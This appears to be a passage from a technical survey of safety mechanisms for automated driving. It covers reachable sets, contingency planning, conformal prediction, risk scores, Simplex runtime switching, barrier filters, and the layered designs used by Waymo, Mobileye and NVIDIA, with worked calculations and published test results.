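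Pek and Althoff argue that RSS cannot give strong guarantees because it assumes that other road users follow common-sense rules, which they may not. Their own guarantee also fails when others ignore traffic law. They also object that RSS has no formal specification for verifying a trajectory. That criticism is weaker now that Strauss and Mitsch have derived a runtime monitor from a computer-checked proof of the longitudinal rules.

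Pek and colleagues point out that only the safety layer needs certification, and that their prototype modules contain a few thousand lines of code. A company could then release a new predictor or planner without repeating the safety case, which is an advantage of any independent check.

### Sets that grow too large in dense traffic

The usual objection is that reachable sets soon cover the whole road. Each set's radius grows with the square of time, so at an acceleration of 8 m/s² it reaches 100 metres after five seconds, before traffic rules reduce it. With cars on all sides, the sets could merge and leave the ego vehicle no free space to move into.

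The group accepts that this happens over long horizons, so it keeps the checked period short. A plan that fails now may also pass a moment later, once new measurements have narrowed down what the neighbours can do. Pek and Althoff cite the 1.64% intervention rate as evidence that the vehicle would not drive too timidly.

That evidence is encouraging but limited. The recorded drives averaged about 44 km/h, so traffic was not gridlocked, and the driver had right of way on most of the roads. Missing right-of-way rules were still the largest cause of unnecessary interventions, so a route with more give-way junctions would probably have led to more interventions of this kind. Adding those rules should help, but the system would then rely on other drivers to obey them.

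Later researchers still consider the problem unsolved. *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) lists high memory use, long computing times in complex surroundings and dependence on accurate predictions among the challenges for reachable-set methods. *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) computes sets that depend on a direction of motion and updates both the sets and the planned path as the vehicles move. Narrowing a set by direction leaves more road available to the automated vehicle, but if the direction is predicted, a wrong prediction could exclude the movement that the neighbouring vehicle actually makes. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) instead learns the sets during driving from the observed behaviour of neighbouring vehicles.

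## Contingency planning with reachable sets learned while driving

The Munich verifier attaches a fail-safe trajectory to a path the planner has already chosen, so the switch to that trajectory can be abrupt. Contingency planning computes the normal and safe paths together. Both begin with the same short stretch, then split into branches for the different things a neighbour might do. The ego vehicle drives the shared stretch while it determines which branch it needs.

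*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* combines contingency planning with reachable sets based on how each neighbouring vehicle has driven so far. These sets can be much smaller than worst-case ones, which leaves the ego vehicle more room. They protect the ego vehicle only while its neighbours keep driving within the range they have already shown.

### One start and several branches

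Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, and a car 40 metres ahead in the next lane is travelling at 25 m/s and gaining on a lorry. If the car pulls out, as it may, the ego vehicle should slow to 25 m/s and end up at least 30 metres behind it, which is the RSS distance at that speed with the braking values given earlier.

| Plan | First second | If the car pulls out | If the car stays in its lane |
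|---|---|---|---|
| For the likeliest outcome only | Hold 30 m/s | No response prepared | No loss |
| One path for both outcomes | Brake at 2 m/s² | Ends 34 m behind | Loses 19 m of progress in 5 s |
| Shared start, two branches | Ease off at 1 m/s² | Brakes at 2 m/s², ends 31 m behind | Speeds up again, loses 1 m |

The planner repeats the calculation many times a second, so it can keep postponing the decision as long as both branches remain possible.

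Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024), in *RACP*, write the cost that the planner minimises as:

total cost = cost of the shared stretch + Σ p(λ) × cost of the branch for λ

Here λ is a possible intention of the other driver, such as keeping lane, and p(λ) is its probability. The probabilities also affect the shared stretch. In one illustration, the ego vehicle speeds up slightly while it predicts that its neighbour will keep its lane. When it predicts a lane change, it slows and steers a little away.

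The number of branches grows exponentially with the number of neighbours. In *An Efficient Risk-aware Branch MPC for Automated Driving* (2024), two neighbours with two possible behaviours each require four branches. Five neighbours with three manoeuvres each would require 243. In their review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that planners usually have to discard branches in dense traffic and may discard a critical one. Any safety guarantee covers only the branches in the plan, so it does not cover a cut-in that the predictor leaves out.

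Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, reduce the number by merging. Their learned predictor outputs six paths for each road user. For each prediction, the planner computes the space through which the ego vehicle could drive. It merges spaces that largely overlap and keeps only the part they have in common, so one branch is safe for several predictions. They tested the method in 100 simulated merges with three other vehicles:

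| Planner | Completed | Aborted | Collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest prediction only | 87 | 7 | 6 | 6.8 m/s |
| One path for the four likeliest predictions | 87 | 13 | 0 | 6.4 m/s |
| Two branches | 96 | 4 | 0 | 8.2 m/s |

Branching avoided the first planner's collisions and most of the second planner's hesitation. However, if more than two groups of predictions remain after merging, the two-branch planner keeps only the most probable ones, so its plan can still omit a rare cut-in.

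Mustafa and colleagues also found that planning only for the most likely intention led to collisions, while their contingency planner had none. They report collision rates for the first approach of 2.74% over 30 overtaking runs and 3.94% over 100 T-junction runs. Neither rate corresponds to a whole number of runs, so these figures are better evidence that collisions happened than of how often they happened.

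*CoPlanner* (2025) uses a generative model to produce the plan's shared segment and branches, along with the movements of surrounding traffic. Zheng and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee that a workable plan will still exist in the next cycle.

### Choosing when to commit

The planner has to decide how long the shared stretch should be. If the branches split too early, the ego vehicle commits to one before the other driver's intention is clear. If they split late, it has to stay safe for incompatible outcomes for longer, which usually means slowing down. In the example above, an ego vehicle that holds 30 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s² has 1.6 seconds to decide. If it waits longer and the car pulls out, it can no longer keep the 30-metre gap.

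The planner's two branches may stop being compatible before the predictor is certain enough about other road users' intentions. At a simulated junction with 12 other road users, Bouzidi and colleagues' planner estimated that it would need 1.7 seconds to predict their intentions with enough certainty, but its two branches were compatible for only 0.9 seconds. It replaced the more ambitious branch with a cautious one that allowed a longer wait. Where no cautious alternative exists, the method shortens the wait to what is feasible, and the ego vehicle commits to a branch while the others' intentions are still uncertain.

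Mustafa and colleagues use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities as the other vehicle moves. Suppose the predictor gives a lane change a 5% chance, and each new observation of sideways movement is six times as likely if the driver is changing lanes. The probability rises to 24% after one observation, 65% after two and 92% after three. This calculation assumes the observations are independent, but successive readings of the same drift are correlated, so the probability can rise too quickly.

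Zheng and colleagues note that the ego vehicle's position and speed can also affect whether a neighbour cuts in, and that many planners ignore this. In Mustafa and colleagues' overtaking tests, the ego vehicle's first move towards the other lane made the simulated driver less likely to change lanes. But they had programmed that driver to favour the action least likely to cause a collision, and real drivers may be less accommodating.

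### Learning how hard a neighbour manoeuvres

The planner in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* uses only two branches, however many neighbours there are. The normal branch assumes each neighbour will keep its current velocity. The safe branch avoids every position a neighbour could reach with the accelerations in its learned set. Both branches extend four seconds ahead and share their first five steps, about 0.4 seconds.

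The learned set is an ellipse on a graph with acceleration along the road on one axis and acceleration across it on the other. An ellipse centred on zero contains all pairs of accelerations for which:

(a_x / A)² + (a_y / B)² ≤ 1

A and B are the ellipse's half-widths. The real ellipse may also be tilted or off-centre. The planner starts with a deliberately small ellipse, based on assumed accelerations of ±0.2 m/s² along the road and ±0.1 m/s² across it. It then estimates each neighbour's acceleration every 0.08 seconds. Only when a value falls outside the ellipse does the planner replace it with the smallest ellipse that contains both the old one and the new value. Updating only then saves computing time and prevents the plan from jittering.

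The set can therefore grow but never shrink. It stays close to its starting size if the driver is calm, but after a single swerve it stays large for as long as the planner tracks the vehicle.

As with the Munich sets, the reach grows with the square of time, so small differences in the ellipse matter a great deal after four seconds:

| Acceleration in one direction | Extra reach after 2 s | Extra reach after 4 s |
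|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s² | 0.2 m | 0.8 m |
| 0.2 m/s² | 0.4 m | 1.6 m |
| 1 m/s² | 2 m | 8 m |
| 3 m/s² | 6 m | 24 m |

The planner adds the vehicles' dimensions and an allowance for measurement error. Noise can also enlarge the ellipse itself. An error of 0.1 m/s between two speed readings 0.08 seconds apart looks like an acceleration of 1.25 m/s². A filter smooths out some of this noise, but any false value that gets through enlarges the set permanently.

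### The barrier constraint and its guarantee

The safe branch must stay outside the area each neighbour could reach. Let d be the ego vehicle's distance from the centre of that area, scaled so that d = 1 on its edge. For each step k of the plan, the constraint is:

d_(k+1) − 1 ≥ (1 − α) × (d_k − 1)

The number α, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the ego vehicle may approach the edge. If d is 1.5, its next value must be at least 1.1 when α is 0.8, and at least 1.4 when α is 0.2. This barrier constraint ensures that a vehicle that starts outside the edge and obeys the constraint can never cross the edge. The choice of α made little difference in the tests, where raising it from 0.2 to 1 brought the ego vehicle less than 4 centimetres closer to other traffic.

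The paper proves that if a safe branch exists now, one will exist at every later step and the ego vehicle will not collide. The proof uses the same kind of induction as the Munich method, with the rest of the previous safe branch as the fallback. It requires bounded measurement errors and a final state from which the vehicle can remain safe, for example by braking.

The guarantee's most important condition is that no neighbour's learned set changes within the planning horizon. When a driver first behaves worse than before, the set grows, and the old safe branch may run through it. The ego vehicle cannot predict when this will happen. The guarantee then lapses, and the vehicle depends on replanning in time. If the planner finds no solution, the vehicle follows the remaining collision-free part of its previous path or, as a last resort, makes an emergency stop.

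The tested planner also differs from the one in the proofs. The theorems assume α = 1 and a curve flexible enough to reproduce every step of the old path, while the tests used α = 0.8 and a much simpler curve. The paper argues that the proof extends to practical curves, but doesn't work out the extension in full.

### Tests on recorded traffic and model cars

The main simulation places the ego vehicle in dense motorway traffic from the NGSIM recordings. A car in the leftmost lane moves right, pauses in the second lane, then suddenly moves right again as the ego vehicle approaches at 20 m/s. The researchers varied the initial time gap between 4.5 and 5.5 seconds and ran each of the 11 settings three times.

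| Planner | Collisions in 33 runs | Average speed | Peak sideways jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-velocity forecast, no branches | 6 | 20.2 m/s | 3.8 m/s³ |
| Constant-velocity forecast in both branches | 9 | 19.9 m/s | 3.2 m/s³ |
| Learned sets, no branches | 0 | 14.3 m/s | 10.2 m/s³ |
| Worst-case sets (±3 m/s²), two branches | 0 | 15.8 m/s | 7.1 m/s³ |
| Learned sets, two branches | 0 | 19.3 m/s | 3.1 m/s³ |

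With the full method, the vehicle drove almost as fast as it did with the planners that crashed. It drove slowest, and made the most abrupt sideways movements, when the planner used learned sets without branches. Part of that difference may come from the optimisation solver, because the two planners without branches used a different one.

Thirty-three runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 9%, and all of them are variations of one cut-in. That cut-in also suited the method because the other car had already made one lane change before its dangerous move, so the planner had a chance to enlarge its set in time. The test does not show how the planner would handle a driver who gave no such warning.

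The method also avoided collisions when measurements were noisier, but it drove more slowly. With ten times the usual noise variance, its average speed fell from 19.3 to 15.9 m/s, about the same as the worst-case planner's, so noisy sensors can cancel most of the benefit of learning.

In a simulated junction without traffic lights, an oncoming car suddenly turned across the ego vehicle's path. The ego vehicle passed with 0.55 metres to spare when it used the method, but crashed with both constant-velocity planners. The researchers then tested the method with two one-tenth-scale model cars. One overtook the other at a target speed of 3 m/s while the car being overtaken moved into its path, either steadily or erratically. The overtaking car passed safely in both cases, and the learned set grew faster when the other car moved erratically. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, so these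 experiments did not test the method with a vehicle's own sensors.

### Conformal prediction

Learned ellipses record what one neighbour has done, while the conformal regions introduced in the first section come from a predictor's past errors, usually over many vehicles. To set the size of such a region, suppose engineers compare 19 past forecasts with where the vehicles really were two seconds later. The errors in metres, sorted by size, are:

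0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 4.2

For n past errors and a permitted miss rate δ, the radius is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 19 past errors and a miss rate of 10%, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest error is 1.6 metres, so the planner draws a circle of that radius around the next forecast. When the new error is ranked with the 19 past errors, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, so the chance that it is no larger than 1.6 metres is at least 18 in 20.

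This works for any predictor, good or bad, but higher certainty requires a larger radius and eventually more data. For 95%, the radius grows to 4.2 metres. For 99%, k would be 20, but there are only 19 errors, so the engineers would need at least 99 past cases. For 95% certainty over a whole path of 20 steps, one simple method is to allow a miss rate of 0.25% at each step, which requires at least 399 cases.

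The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that the probabilities would be the same wherever the new case fell among the old ones. The first section's warning about rare cut-ins applies here too. If the 4.2-metre error came from the only lane change among the 19 forecasts, that lane change falls outside the 90% circle.

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) places such regions around the forecasts of an LSTM and requires the planner to avoid them. It guarantees safety with a user-chosen probability, and its experiments include a car in the CARLA simulator. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds similar regions into two other planners.

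New conditions can break exchangeability. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) worked with small camera-driven cars and other systems in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*. They note that a safety evaluator not updated after training often becomes unreliable when conditions shift, so they adapt theirs during operation. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) describes earlier conformal planners' guarantees as limited to familiar conditions and adds a safe fallback controller for unfamiliar ones.

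The ego vehicle's own driving can also break the assumption. Suppose engineers collect prediction errors from a car that leaves small gaps, and 5% of its neighbours cut in. The region covers every case except the cut-ins, so it is right 95% of the time. If a new planner leaves larger gaps and 15% of neighbours cut in, coverage falls to 85%, although the predictor is unchanged. Collecting new errors with the new planner would help, but updating the region's radius to match them changes how the vehicle drives, which can change the errors again.

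*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) applies a version that adjusts as it goes. The usual rule changes the permitted miss rate after each forecast:

new δ = old δ + γ × (target − miss)

"Miss" is 1 if the real position was outside the region and 0 if it was inside, and γ sets how fast δ adjusts. If the target and the current δ are both 10% and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers δ to 8.2%, which widens the next region, while a success raises it to 10.2%, which narrows the region slightly. This keeps the long-run share of misses near the target even when traffic changes, but it doesn't guarantee that the region will contain the real position at any particular moment.

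### Risk scores from several predicted paths

A region treats every position inside it alike. A risk score also accounts for how likely each movement is and how bad the resulting crash would be. Wang, Alonso-Mora and Wang (2022), in *Probabilistic Risk Metric for Highway Driving Leveraging Multi-Modal Trajectory Predictions*, define it as:

risk = maximum over time of Σ (manoeuvre probability × collision probability × severity)

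The sum covers staying in lane, changing lanes to the left and changing lanes to the right. One LSTM-based model estimates the probability of each manoeuvre, and another predicts a path for each, with its uncertainty. In the earlier risk measure that this one builds on, severity is a crash energy that depends on the vehicles' masses and relative speed. For two 1,500-kilogram cars with a relative speed of 10 m/s, this energy is about 19 kilojoules.

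Suppose a predictor gives a neighbouring vehicle a 5% chance of cutting in, with a 40% risk of collision if it does, and a 95% chance of keeping its lane, with a 0.1% risk. The score is about 0.39 kilojoules, almost all of it from the cut-in. If the predictor instead puts the chance of a cut-in at 0.5%, the score falls to 0.06 kilojoules, although a cut-in would be just as dangerous. A cut-in that the predictor misses therefore adds almost nothing to the score, whereas a reachable set that contains the cut-in does not depend on its probability.

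Risk scores are still useful for choosing between plans because they let the ego vehicle prefer a small chance of a light scrape to a similar chance of a violent crash. A reachable set cannot distinguish between the two. Wang and colleagues also found that their score identified potential crashes earlier because of the prediction model. Mustafa and colleagues calculate risk as a similar product and reject any path whose risk exceeds a threshold. At the T-junction, when the branches split after two seconds or less, their planner could not always find a path within the threshold. It then took the drivable path with the lowest risk, so the threshold does not guarantee that risk stays below it. They also warn that the probabilities from prediction models are usually poor and that relying on them alone could lead to collisions.

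*Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* removes high-risk areas from the ego vehicle's reachable set. It calculates risk from predicted paths, so the set may still include an area that a neighbour enters unexpectedly.

### A calm neighbour that swerves

In the earlier motorway example, two cars drive side by side with 1.7 metres between them. If the neighbour has never accelerated sideways by more than 0.1 m/s², its learned set extends only 0.8 metres towards the ego vehicle over four seconds. The safe branch can stay alongside, so the ego vehicle does not need to drop back.

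Now the neighbour suddenly accelerates sideways. Its reachable set grows at the next measurement, and the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² after a response time of half a second. The ego vehicle must fall back 4.5 metres to get clear.

| Sideways acceleration | Time until contact | Distance gained by braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 1.8 s | 5.4 m | No collision |
| 2 m/s² | 1.3 s | 1.9 m | Collision |
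| 3 m/s² | 1.1 s | 1.0 m | Collision |

In the mildest case, the learned set does better than RSS would because it responds to the first unusual acceleration rather than to a shrinking gap. This advantage depends on measuring sideways acceleration quickly. For the sharper swerves, the set grows too late. A planner that had allowed for ±3 m/s² from the start would not have stayed alongside the other vehicle.

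The same problem arises when the car ahead has only ever slowed gently. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s. Under a learned set based on braking at 0.2 m/s², the front car falls at most 1.6 metres short of where it would be at constant speed after four seconds, so a gap of 15 metres looks ample. If the front car brakes hard instead, the cars collide at 30 km/h, as calculated in the previous section for the same speed and gap.

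Adaptive conformal prediction has a similar weakness, because its prediction region shrinks during a long run of accurate forecasts. If a vehicle then swerves outside the region, the swerve counts as one of the permitted misses, so the guarantee can still hold even if there is a collision. A risk score based on updated beliefs will also be low after a calm period, and it needs several observations to rise again.

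In the first section's terms, the learned ellipse replaces an assumption, because it uses the neighbour's past behaviour instead of a fixed limit on what the neighbour might do. Starting from the worst case would restore the protection, as the paper points out, but if the set never shrinks, observations would then never change it. Designers could instead use the rule-based reachable set as a minimum and let observation only enlarge it. That would give up some of the speed gained in the NGSIM test, where the planner with learned sets averaged 19.3 m/s and the worst-case planner averaged 15.8 m/s. Traffic rules exclude many of the worst-case movements, so they might reduce this loss, but the experiments did not include this combination.

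## Runtime switching between a learned driver and a simple safety controller

The contingency planner and the Munich verifier both must compute new escape paths many times a second. Simplex, an older design from control engineering, can work with a much simpler fallback, such as a controller that only brakes. Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, which means checking a complex controller while it runs and overriding it when a check fails.

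In a Simplex vehicle, the complex controller is the learned driver, which normally steers and sets the speed. A simple controller that engineers can verify stands by. At every step, a decision module checks whether the vehicle is about to leave its safety envelope and, if so, gives control to the simple controller. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the simple controller then drives for at least a second and until the vehicle is back inside the envelope. Without a minimum period, control could switch back and forth between the two controllers.

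A second copy of the learned driver would be a poor substitute for the simple controller. It would help if a computer failed, but it would misjudge other cars in the same way as the first copy.

### Choosing the moment to switch

The decision module must switch while the simple controller can still avoid a collision. The right moment therefore depends on how hard that controller can brake and how quickly it responds. For a stationary obstacle ahead, the vehicle must switch no later than this distance:

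switching distance = v·ρ + v²/(2a)

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, a is the simple controller's braking and ρ is the response time, which includes the wait until the next check. If the learned driver might accelerate during that time, the distance must also allow for that acceleration, as it does in RSS.

A fixed time-to-collision threshold is easier to program but ignores braking ability. The table compares a two-second threshold with the distance needed for a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s².

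| Speed | Distance needed | Distance at two seconds | Result of the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s (29 km/h) | 9.3 m | 16 m | Brakes 6.7 m too early |
| 18 m/s (65 km/h) | 36 m | 36 m | Stops just in time |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 90 m | 60 m | Hits the obstacle at 68 km/h |

On a wet road where the simple controller can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 49.5 metres to stop from 18 m/s, so switching at the same threshold would be 13.5 metres too late.

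Li and colleagues tested a two-second threshold with a learned driver on 16 simulated routes. The driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, fell from 32.5 to 22.0, the lowest of the ten set-ups they compared. The vehicle kept making emergency stops for false alarms until it ran out of time. The threshold acts too early at low town speeds, which may be part of the reason.

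### Detecting the obstacle in time

The safety layer also has to detect an obstacle before the vehicle reaches the switching distance, and this limits how fast the vehicle may drive. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, start from an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which finds obstacles in lidar data with a geometric method instead of a neural network. The method is certain to detect an obstacle that is tall enough for its distance:

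height ≥ k × distance + c

The constants k and c depend on the sensor and the method's settings. With invented values of k = 0.01 and c = 0.2 metres, the safety layer can reliably detect an obstacle 0.7 metres high from 50 metres away. With the braking values above, the vehicle may drive at up to 78 km/h. For an obstacle 0.4 metres high, the detection distance falls to 20 metres and the maximum permitted speed to 46 km/h.

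Perception Simplex can respond only with a full stop and has no information about lanes, so an obstacle beside the lane can cause an unnecessary stop. Synergistic Simplex is designed to reduce such stops by letting the two layers exchange information. Its developers include Lui Sha, who pioneered the original Simplex design.

### What the two layers exchange

If the learned driver proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the constraint that the action broke, such as the position of an obstacle. The learned driver then computes a new action. If that action is also unsafe, the safety layer brakes.

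Every action must either pass the check or come from the simple controller, so the guarantee holds even if the learned driver's second plan also fails the check. However, the check must never pass an unsafe action, and the simple controller must always have a safe response available. The second round of planning also takes time, which designers must add to the response time. At 20 m/s, each extra tenth of a second adds two metres to the switching distance.

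The learned driver sends its estimate of the lane boundaries to the safety layer. The safety layer then brakes for an obstacle in the ego vehicle's lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything further away.

According to Bansal and colleagues, safety standards for cars and aircraft software prohibit a safety layer from using unverified learned outputs. They propose an exception for outputs that are independent of the learned obstacle detector, meaning that neither function uses the other's results. Lane detection meets this condition in their design, but a learned filter that cleaned the data before obstacle detection would not, because one error in it could hide an obstacle from both layers.

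Lane detection and obstacle detection can still fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error leads to an unsafe action, f₂ the same probability for an obstacle error with no safety layer, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. If both detectors fail, the chance of an unsafe action is as follows:

| Design | Formula | Example: f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9, f₃ = 0.5 |
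|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 92% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 56% |

In this invented example, sharing the lane estimate nearly triples the chance of an unsafe action. The overall increase in risk is therefore marginal, as Bansal and colleagues describe it, only if the two detectors rarely fail together.

### Tests with a hidden obstacle

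The researchers tested the design in the CARLA simulator with TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model. They recorded the model's actions on a clear road, then replayed them with a stationary obstacle added. The learned driver therefore behaved as if it had missed the obstacle, and every design faced the same fault. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the ego vehicle's lane and ten times with it in a neighbouring lane.

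| Design | Collisions, obstacle in ego lane | Routes completed, obstacle in ego lane | Routes completed, obstacle in neighbouring lane | Average time of completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex (lane information only) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

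No design hit the obstacle in the neighbouring lane. Lane information prevented most of the needless stops in this scenario, but the vehicle still took longer than the learned driver alone, which drove too fast for the safety layer to guarantee a stop.

Neither protected vehicle completed the route when the obstacle was in its lane, because each run ended once the car came to a full stop. The runs therefore do not show whether either vehicle could have driven around the obstacle and continued.

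TransFuser++ cannot accept constraints, so the researchers tested the second chance to plan separately, in the nuPlan simulator. The vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs (74%), because its planner often began a lane change before reaching the braking zone. The researchers compared this with the CARLA runs, which used a different driving model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the exchange of information. They did not test both directions of exchange together.

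The guarantee assumes stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection. Bansal and colleagues point out that it also holds for vehicles moving away, since their movement only adds room, and conclude that it applies to motorways with separate carriageways. This reasoning can fail when a vehicle cuts in closer than the ego vehicle's stopping distance, because a vehicle that is moving away at first can then brake.

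Lane-based rules also respond late to a vehicle that drifts into the lane. In the earlier motorway example, a rule like this one would require braking only when the adjacent vehicle reaches the lane marking, after 0.85 seconds. RSS, which measures the gap between the cars, triggers after 0.29 seconds.

### Correcting an action instead of switching

Switching replaces the learned driver's whole action, even when a slight change would be enough. A control barrier filter instead looks for the smallest change that keeps the vehicle safe. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Xu, Che and Alrifaee, 2025) presents one that keeps a vehicle away from road edges of any shape.

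Let h be the vehicle's distance from the edge. Leaving out a negligible tuning term, the filter picks the action closest to the planner's for which:

expected h after the next step ≥ (1 − α) × h

The contingency planner in the previous section uses a constraint of the same form. Here α is 0.1 and a step lasts 0.05 seconds, so the vehicle may cover at most a tenth of its remaining distance to the edge in each step. It may approach at up to 2 m/s when it is one metre from the edge, and at up to 0.4 m/s at 20 centimetres. If the planner's action already satisfies the constraint, the filter does not change it. The filter weights changes in acceleration 30 times as heavily as changes in steering, so it tends to steer away from the edge rather than brake.

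The researchers deliberately used an undertrained driving policy. They ran each scenario five times for 30 seconds and put the vehicle back on the road after every collision.

| Scenario | Average collisions per run without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory road network with motorway merges | 28.6 | 0 |
| German motorway interchange | 26.2 | 0 |
| Urban intersection | 11.0 | 0 |
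| Artificial intersection with curved lanes | 7.0 | 0 |

Each step took less than 25 milliseconds to compute, fast enough for use while driving. However, all of these collisions were with the edge of the road, because the filter does not account for other vehicles. The simulated car was also only 16 centimetres long, and its acceleration and braking limits were 40 m/s², about five times the hard-braking rate of a road car in the earlier examples.

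The tighter those limits are, the fewer ways a car has to satisfy the constraint. Xu and colleagues warn that there may be no valid action when a road suddenly narrows, especially if the limits are tight. A vehicle with such a filter therefore still needs a fallback, such as a simple braking controller.

To extend the filter to an adjacent vehicle, designers would have to specify how that vehicle might move during the next step. They could use a motion predictor instead of an assumption, but this would carry the risk described in the first section. The 2026 filter by Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee avoids this choice by assuming that all vehicles cooperate.

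### What the safety layer must not share

A safety layer is useful only if it still works when the learned driver fails. Mobileye's design for this uses a primary system that proposes a path, a guardian that checks it, and a fallback system that supplies another path if the guardian rejects the first. Unlike the simple controller in Simplex, the fallback is a second complete driving system.

Mobileye explains that a majority vote among three systems works for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to brake. It can fail for lane shape, which RSS needs to measure distances, because the three systems may give three different answers. Braking whenever any one of three sensors triggers it is more cautious but would triple the rate of unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*.

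With a guardian, the system gives a wrong result only if at least two of its three parts fail. If each part fails independently with probability ε, the chance of this is 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 3 in a million for ε = 1 in 1,000. This estimate depends on independence, a condition Mobileye's slides state explicitly. If an error in tracking software shared by all three parts disables them once in 10,000 cases, the combined failure rate rises to about 103 in a million, or 34 times as high.

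The table applies this reasoning to a learned driver and its safety layer.

| Shared part | Possible error | Effect on the safety layer | Way to separate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Glare hides a car from the cameras | It does not detect the car either | Use a separate lidar or radar |
| Tracking | The software underestimates a neighbour's sideways speed | It raises the alarm too late | Estimate positions and speeds separately, with a margin for error |
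| Lane assignment | The estimated lane marking is half a metre out | It treats a car in the ego lane as if it were next door | Measure the distance to the ego vehicle's own path |
| Prediction | The predictor misses a cut-in | It leaves too little room | Use fixed limits on the neighbour's movement |

Tracking may be the easiest of these to overlook, because two checks with different rules can still depend on the same list of objects, as in the motorway example.

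Full separation also has drawbacks. Extra sensors are expensive, and two independent trackers will sometimes disagree about a harmless object. If the vehicle always follows the more cautious tracker, it brakes more often when it doesn't need to. In the CARLA tests of Synergistic Simplex, the two layers detected obstacles by different methods, but both used lidar data, so a lidar fault could affect both.

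### Errors of meaning

Even a fully independent distance check can miss some errors. Li and colleagues argue that RSS, barrier filters and Simplex switches usually work with distances and speeds, so they are not designed to detect errors of meaning. If a driving model misreads an instruction to turn left and turns right into an empty street, or stops for an object that does not exist, every distance remains safe.

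A wrong turn may only delay the vehicle, but it can also lead it into oncoming traffic. Two cars approaching each other, each at 15 m/s, need 52.5 metres between them to stop if both respond within half a second and brake at 6 m/s². A distance check might still prevent a collision, but it would not have prevented the wrong turn.

Li and colleagues built a Simplex monitor to detect such errors. One check requires the planned path to point at least 20 degrees towards the correct side as the vehicle approaches a junction where it should turn. Another detects when the vehicle applies throttle for about 1.5 seconds without moving forward. If either check fails, a rule-based driver takes over, using the simulator's map and the true positions of other vehicles. Neither check triggered in 96 runs, so the experiment provides no evidence that the monitor can catch a misread direction.

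The monitor still affected the driving because it also capped steering and throttle at every step. Li and colleagues had improved the model's driving by adding descriptions of nearby hazards to its instructions, but the driving score fell from 40.5 to 35.7 when they also switched on the monitor. They concluded that the steering cap had cut evasive manoeuvres short. The confidence intervals of the two scores overlap slightly, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Unlike a barrier filter, the cap did not adjust to how close the vehicle was to danger.

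Some companies use a slower learned model to interpret the scene. In Waymo's example, the model can prompt a robotaxi to turn around or take another route when a vehicle is burning on the road ahead, even if the lanes beside it are physically clear. Mobileye is developing a layer that separates slow reasoning about context from fast safety decisions, according to *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026). These models may catch errors that distance rules miss, but they are also learned and carry no comparable guarantee.

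### Layered systems in companies' own documents

Waymo's robotaxis are the clearest example already in driverless service. The company's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that purely end-to-end systems had not met its safety standard at its scale of operation. Waymo would benefit commercially if regulators adopted that standard, because it has a long head start in testing.

Waymo describes its independent validation layer as a "hard backstop" for the learned driver. However, in its 2025 account, the company says that the model that generates trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies on those signals, an error in the model could affect both the plan and the check. Waymo does not disclose which sensors the layer uses, what thresholds it applies, how often it intervenes or what the vehicle does after it rejects a plan.

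NVIDIA, which supplies chips and driving software to carmakers, pairs an end-to-end model with what it calls a classical safety stack. The Mercedes-Benz CLA is the first car to use this software in the United States, where NVIDIA expected a launch by the end of 2026. The driver must still supervise the system. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares describes a similar pairing for a planned robotaxi based on the larger S-Class.

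The safety stack is part of a wider system called Halos. NVIDIA says Halos includes rule-based functions, such as automatic emergency braking and collision warning, and an operating system that keeps software faults from reaching the vehicle's controls. This isolation protects against a crashed program, but it would not correct a wrong position that both stacks used.

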